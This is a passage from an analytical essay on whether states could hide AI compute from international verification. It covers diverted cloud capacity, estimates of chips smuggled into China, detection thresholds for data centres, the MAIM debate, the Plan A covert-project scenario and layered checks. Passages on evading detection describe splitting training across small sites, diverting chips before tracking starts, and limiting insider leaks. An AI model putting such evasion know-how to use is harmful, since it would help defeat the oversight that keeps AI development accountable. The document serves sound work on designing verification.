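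The operator would also have to explain in its accounts why some of its servers earn nothing. If it writes off $26 billion of servers over five years, a gigawatt of capacity without revenue adds about $5 billion a year to its costs. Auditors and shareholders would ask about this, although an AI company could describe the cost as research. A state could avoid the problem by paying for the machines under a classified contract, which would appear in the company's accounts as an ordinary sale. An audit is therefore more likely to reveal capacity diverted without payment than capacity sold to a secret customer.

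Staff would also have to know something about the diversion, because engineers allocate chips to different jobs and other employees would ask why their work had to wait. But only a few hundred people might need to understand its purpose. If each of 500 insiders had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 5%, and only about 12% even at Grimes's highest estimated rate. The real risk may be higher at companies whose staff often move to competitors and take what they know with them.

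### American and Chinese operators

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five belong to listed groups that publish audited annual results and report to investors every quarter. They also increasingly need outside funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined investment would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Lenders to such companies want to know which customers will pay for the machines. Secret German arms work in the 1920s came to light partly because businessmen had lost money on it, and American cloud companies have many more investors who might complain.

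In China the state is more closely involved in planning and owning data centres. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme moves computing work from coastal cities to inland regions with cheap land and power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in China in 2023. ABC Color reports that the Horinger area alone has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, including sites for the state-owned operator China Mobile and two state banks. A government that owns or directs several operators could ask each for a small share of its machines. It could also cover the cost without persuading private lenders.

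The contrast is only partial. China Mobile, the large state banks, Tencent and Alibaba are listed companies with audited accounts. Huawei is unlisted but publishes annual results. American companies can legally do secret government work, and outsiders can't identify the customer from a company's total cloud revenue.

Official Chinese figures for compute are also hard to interpret. Local authorities say Horinger has 146,000 petaflops for AI work, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The newspaper account does not give the precision of those calculations. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations as 16-bit ones, so the total could equal about 74,000 H100e if the calculations are 8-bit, or 148,000 if they are 16-bit. The larger number is more plausible, because Epoch attributes 81,000 to Huawei alone. Officials also say over 80% of Horinger's capacity serves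 Beijing, but that doesn't show which organisations there use it.

The United States has much more commercial compute than China in which to hide a project. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e worldwide. It later estimated that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. If those shares also applied in late 2025, the United States had about 11 million H100e and China about 1.5 million. A secret project with 240,000 H100e would have used about 2% of the American total but 16% of the Chinese one, though China may find it easier to keep operators and investors quiet. Both totals have grown since then, and they may miss some smuggled chips.

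### Could a rival see enough to react?

One proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects depends on outsiders being able to recognise them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominating them with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose organising this threat into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. To work as intended, the threat must target dangerous projects and spare ordinary commercial services.

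The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states would not have enough information to make this distinction. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. He also worries that progress could come in sudden bursts, that many separate laboratories would be hard to monitor, and that spying on them would raise tensions.

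Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, which could start a conflict over ordinary commercial growth. Or American spies might miss an important new model design, and the United States would then fail to respond in time, which could leave one state with an overwhelming advantage.

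Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They argue that leading AI projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies protect their secrets badly. They also think states would have time to act. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They say most projections suggest this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks that another critic, David Abecassis, had suggested it might take.

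The MAIM proposal's point about data centres is persuasive on their existence and rough size. But its red line concerns what the machines are doing, and a data centre running AI systems that do AI research would need the same kind of cooling as one running customer-service chatbots. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

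Activity near this line can grow quickly, judging by Anthropic's own figures. In September 2026 the company said that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so it was not a recursion, and Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings. The increase took six months, and the public learned of it because the company chose to disclose it. In the historical cases, outsiders usually needed years to get a reliable account of a hidden programme's purpose.

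Spies might learn sooner, especially while security at AI companies is poor. Arnold thinks spying would help China more than the United States, because Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have to assist their government. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to agree on verification, including ways to check where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept such measures. Arnold anticipates this argument and responds that some of these tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

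False alarms would remain a danger even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose a state watches 86 foreign data centres, as many as Epoch's survey covered worldwide in September 2026, and one of them contains a dangerous secret project. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising that one and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will suspect about four innocent sites, so each suspected site has only about a one in six chance of containing the project. A government would need much stronger evidence before attacking, probably from an insider or an inspection.

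## Smuggled chips and undeclared data centres

A state could acquire chips that nobody has traced to it and run them in a building that nobody has identified, rather than disguise an AI buildup as commercial growth. Smugglers have already brought large numbers of AI chips into China in violation of American export controls. No comparable case of a large secret AI data centre is public, so arguments about whether one could stay hidden depend on estimates of what outsiders could detect.

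### Chips smuggled into China

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought there was still little smuggling but correctly expected it to grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts six news outlets that independently found large-scale smuggling, totalling tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. In one case, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

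Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers use remotely, a practice American rules generally allow.

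Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, depending on which end of the interval is used. The high total is nearly twice the low one, and outside estimates of the Soviet defence burden in 1980 differed by about the same factor.

The trade was only partly secret. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Many of their customers bought a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. The case shows that a large quantity of chips can leak out of a controlled supply chain, but not that a single user could gather them all for a covert AI project.

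### How Epoch reached its estimate

Epoch used two methods, one for each end of the trade. The first starts with chips that reportedly left legal supply chains. Epoch listed cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, ranging from six chips handled by a college student to about 80,000 in a single alleged scheme. Together they come to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch then reduced this number, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to include smuggling that nobody had detected:

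total smuggled = chips in known cases that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

Suppose that 130,000 H100e from the known cases really arrived. The total then depends heavily on the share that comes to light:

| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 160,000 H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |

These invented totals are close to Epoch's own result for this method, a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about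 earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips, the total would be 150,000. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which would raise the total in this example to about 183,000. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

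Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it has more cases with specific quantities. The average has a narrower interval than either estimate alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. Both methods rely partly on the same journalists, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

Earlier estimates were lower but well within Epoch's range:

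| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch counts 23% more chips through 2025 than Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, does, but it estimates 47% more compute because it thinks more of the chips were recent, faster models. The three estimates are not fully independent, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch's dealer method follows the one CNAS used.

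### The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations

Two sets of allegations account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch's list of cases. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department has accused several Supermicro employees of diverting Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and the front company had no capacity to store or use the number of servers it was ordering. Iraq's orders for growth medium had shown a similar mismatch.

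The other allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch estimates the computing power of the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100e. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. If the gap has an innocent explanation, the total compute in the known cases falls by about two-fifths.

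When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved in court most of the allegations it listed. Megaspeed's chief executive was under scrutiny for close ties to China, but the claim about missing chips came from journalists, and Epoch treats their reporting as weaker evidence than an indictment.

American officials put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer long before the indictment became public, so they evidently already suspected it. A list based on public cases will therefore lag behind what governments know.

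### How large a data centre could stay secret?

Researchers seem to disagree about whether a state could hide the data centres where its chips run. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that searches for secret data centres would be reliable enough to enforce an agreement. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), writes that most AI chips are in giant data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that leading AI projects are too large and hot to bury easily.

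They are talking about data centres of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart also think that outsiders would probably detect a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, which would need about 120 to 130 MW. They worry mainly about clusters of around 5,000 chips, each of which would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. A developer might be able to use many of these clusters together.

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how the chance of detection changes with size. It uses a slightly lower power estimate, of roughly 1 MW for every 1,000 H100e:

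| Compute at one site | Power | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal, but not certain to be found |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Mostly findable, unless the owner is trying to conceal it |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign |

The 10 MW threshold comes partly from a test of a program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its threshold rests on a single public analysis. An intelligence service might do better, but an owner trying to hide a site would make the search harder. The paper concludes that nobody could completely rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

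Smaller sites are also harder to find because there are so many similar buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could eventually visit a thousand sites, but with 30,000 they would need some reason to choose which ones to visit.

Small sites can also do more computing each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together, these trends reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year, or about 23 in two years. A training run that needs 100 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years, well below the threshold.

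However, open developers would benefit from the same improvements and could apply them to far more chips. A small hidden site might therefore match the leading models of a few years earlier while falling further behind the current ones. This lag would be reassuring if the danger came from one state getting ahead of another, but much less so if it came from a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

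### Why track chips rather than buildings?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting at the factory. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, few enough to monitor. When Scher and Thiergart were writing, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, so inspectors who went from building to building would mostly find no AI chips. They would also ask to enter some very sensitive places, such as data centres for classified government networks. Chip records also help if an owner divides the chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor data centre construction, since the two approaches can catch different mistakes.

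Public records already account for most chips. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from an estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, untraced.

That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. Many of the chips probably belong to universities and small companies, so, as with Iraq's weapons, they may be unaccounted for without being hidden.

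If a monitoring system tracked every new chip, investigators would need to search only for chips that had gone missing before tracking began. A state that expected such a system could benefit from diverting chips early. But its hidden stock would stop growing once tracking began, and would become a smaller share of the world's compute as factories made more and better chips.

### A covert project with 0.25% of the world's compute

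The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a detailed scenario about this problem in July 2026. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country puts almost all its chips in data centres that the other can audit. Neither trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if one cheats.

In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development, so the open projects have 200 times as much compute for this work as the covert one.

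The main estimate in the scenario's supplement on covert projects is that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This is an 80% interval, quoted in comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a follow-up post. It assumes that the United States enforces the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. The median is 1.5 million H100e, three times what the covert project has in the scenario. According to the follow-up discussion, the median does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project.

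Investigators in the plan would find most chips in large data centres and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. These figures seem optimistic compared with the 95% in *How to Catch a GPU*, but governments could demand sales records that public researchers cannot see.

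The group argues that a covert project would be slow, because compute is a main driver of AI progress, but does not claim that every such project would be caught at the start. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) with the chips it had hidden. The group expects that by 2040 there will be better lie detectors and ways to audit AI without revealing its owner's secrets, and it is very confident that these would rule out a covert project. It is less sure about detection without such tools, but still thinks investigators would very likely find a project of this size.

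The smuggling record is a reason to doubt the 0.25% figure. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute, twelve times that share. Under Plan A, however, both governments would help track chips, whereas smugglers could sell openly in China and had to get past only the American controls. On the other hand, a government running its own diversion programme could be better organised than a crowd of dealers. The scenario team had "different intuitions" about covert projects and says it remains substantially uncertain.

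A small share of the world's compute can still be a large amount. With 500,000 H100e, the covert project would have more than twice as much compute as any single data centre had before June 2025. It might be far behind the leading projects of 2029 and still be able to build the kinds of models that had worried governments a few years earlier.

### Could better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

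The most important criticism of Plan A is that algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post worried that researchers might publish a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. Plan A requires AI research to be transparent, so a covert project could read about the method. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the example of companies finding a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which it calls "a huge gift" to any covert project.

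The reply is that the scenario limits algorithmic progress for this reason and gets most of its progress from additional compute, which does not spread to covert projects in the same way. Another commenter defends the plan by claiming that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. The commenter gives no evidence for the figure, but if it is right, a hidden project would gain less from published research than an open one would.

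A commenter on the follow-up post compares the hidden compute to human brains. On one rough estimate, a brain does the equivalent of a million billion calculations a second, about as many as one H100 can do. By that measure, the median hidden project would have the processing power of at least 1.5 million brains. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, but the comparison illustrates that 0.75% of the world's compute is still a large amount in absolute terms.

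Tom Davidson, another critic, is more worried about declared chips than hidden ones. Plan A lets the world build an enormous amount of compute but restricts how developers may use it. He calls this compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. How quickly they could convert the declared data centres would then matter much more than a hidden 0.25%.

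### Training one model at many sites

With Nvidia's latest chips, 500,000 H100e would need more than 400 MW. Outsiders would probably notice that much power use at one site, so a covert project of this size might have to be spread across many smaller sites. Its danger would then depend partly on how well separate data centres can train a single model.

Large companies already train models across several data centres, as Google did with early versions of Gemini. Public estimates suggest that one of these versions was trained on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or 49,000 to 78,000 chips in all. Google had large sites connected by its own fast network, so its success does not show that a state could do the same with small secret sites.

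Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve enough to worry governments. They imagine a training run on 100,000 H100 chips, split among 20 data centres, that costs 30% more than it would at one site. A state determined to break an agreement could afford that. But the 30% is only an illustration, and they say it is unclear how far the field will get.

Dispersal would also create the problems German aircraft makers had in 1944, and each site would need technicians, deliveries and a cover story. More of the risk of discovery would therefore come from people and less from satellites.

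### Several checks at once

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of checks, each of which could ideally verify an agreement by itself. The paper, a working paper from the RAND research institute that has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

Three of the layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. They mostly help inspectors check what declared chips are doing. To guard against secret sites, inspectors under the proposal would also check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. These checks should reveal whether large numbers of chips have gone missing, though existing chips would be harder to include than new ones.

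The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and inspections of suspected sites are only supplements, because both could miss a well-hidden data centre or a group of small ones. Inspections would therefore play a much smaller role than they did in Germany or Iraq. Both methods would still be useful after a tip, and a state that tried hard to evade them might have to involve more suppliers and workers, any of whom could talk.

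Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited for three well-known AI models. The formula for leaks gives a rough idea of how much a whistleblower programme would have to achieve with teams of that size:

| Model | People credited | Chance of a leak in a year at 1 in 10,000 per person | At 1 in 1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 3% | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 5% | 41% |
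| Gemini | 1,254 | 12% | 71% |

At the lower rate, even the largest team would probably keep a secret for several years. A programme that offered rewards, anonymity and regular private meetings with inspectors might make people much more willing to talk, although nobody knows whether it could raise the rate tenfold. The counts also leave out many people who might notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. But a state could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely, and AI systems may take over some of their work.

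Several checks are better than one because a hidden project has to escape them all. Suppose that chip records have a 50% chance of exposing it, whistleblowers 40% and intelligence agencies 30%. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance of discovery is 79%. But intelligence agencies get some of their information from the same insiders who might become whistleblowers. If the agencies could find only projects that a whistleblower would have revealed anyway, the chance of discovery would fall to 70%.

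The layers also differ in how soon governments could use them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. The security features in today's chips are probably not strong enough to resist a determined state, and replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Governments could start keeping better sales and location records much sooner, and the longer they wait, the more chip histories investigators would have to reconstruct.
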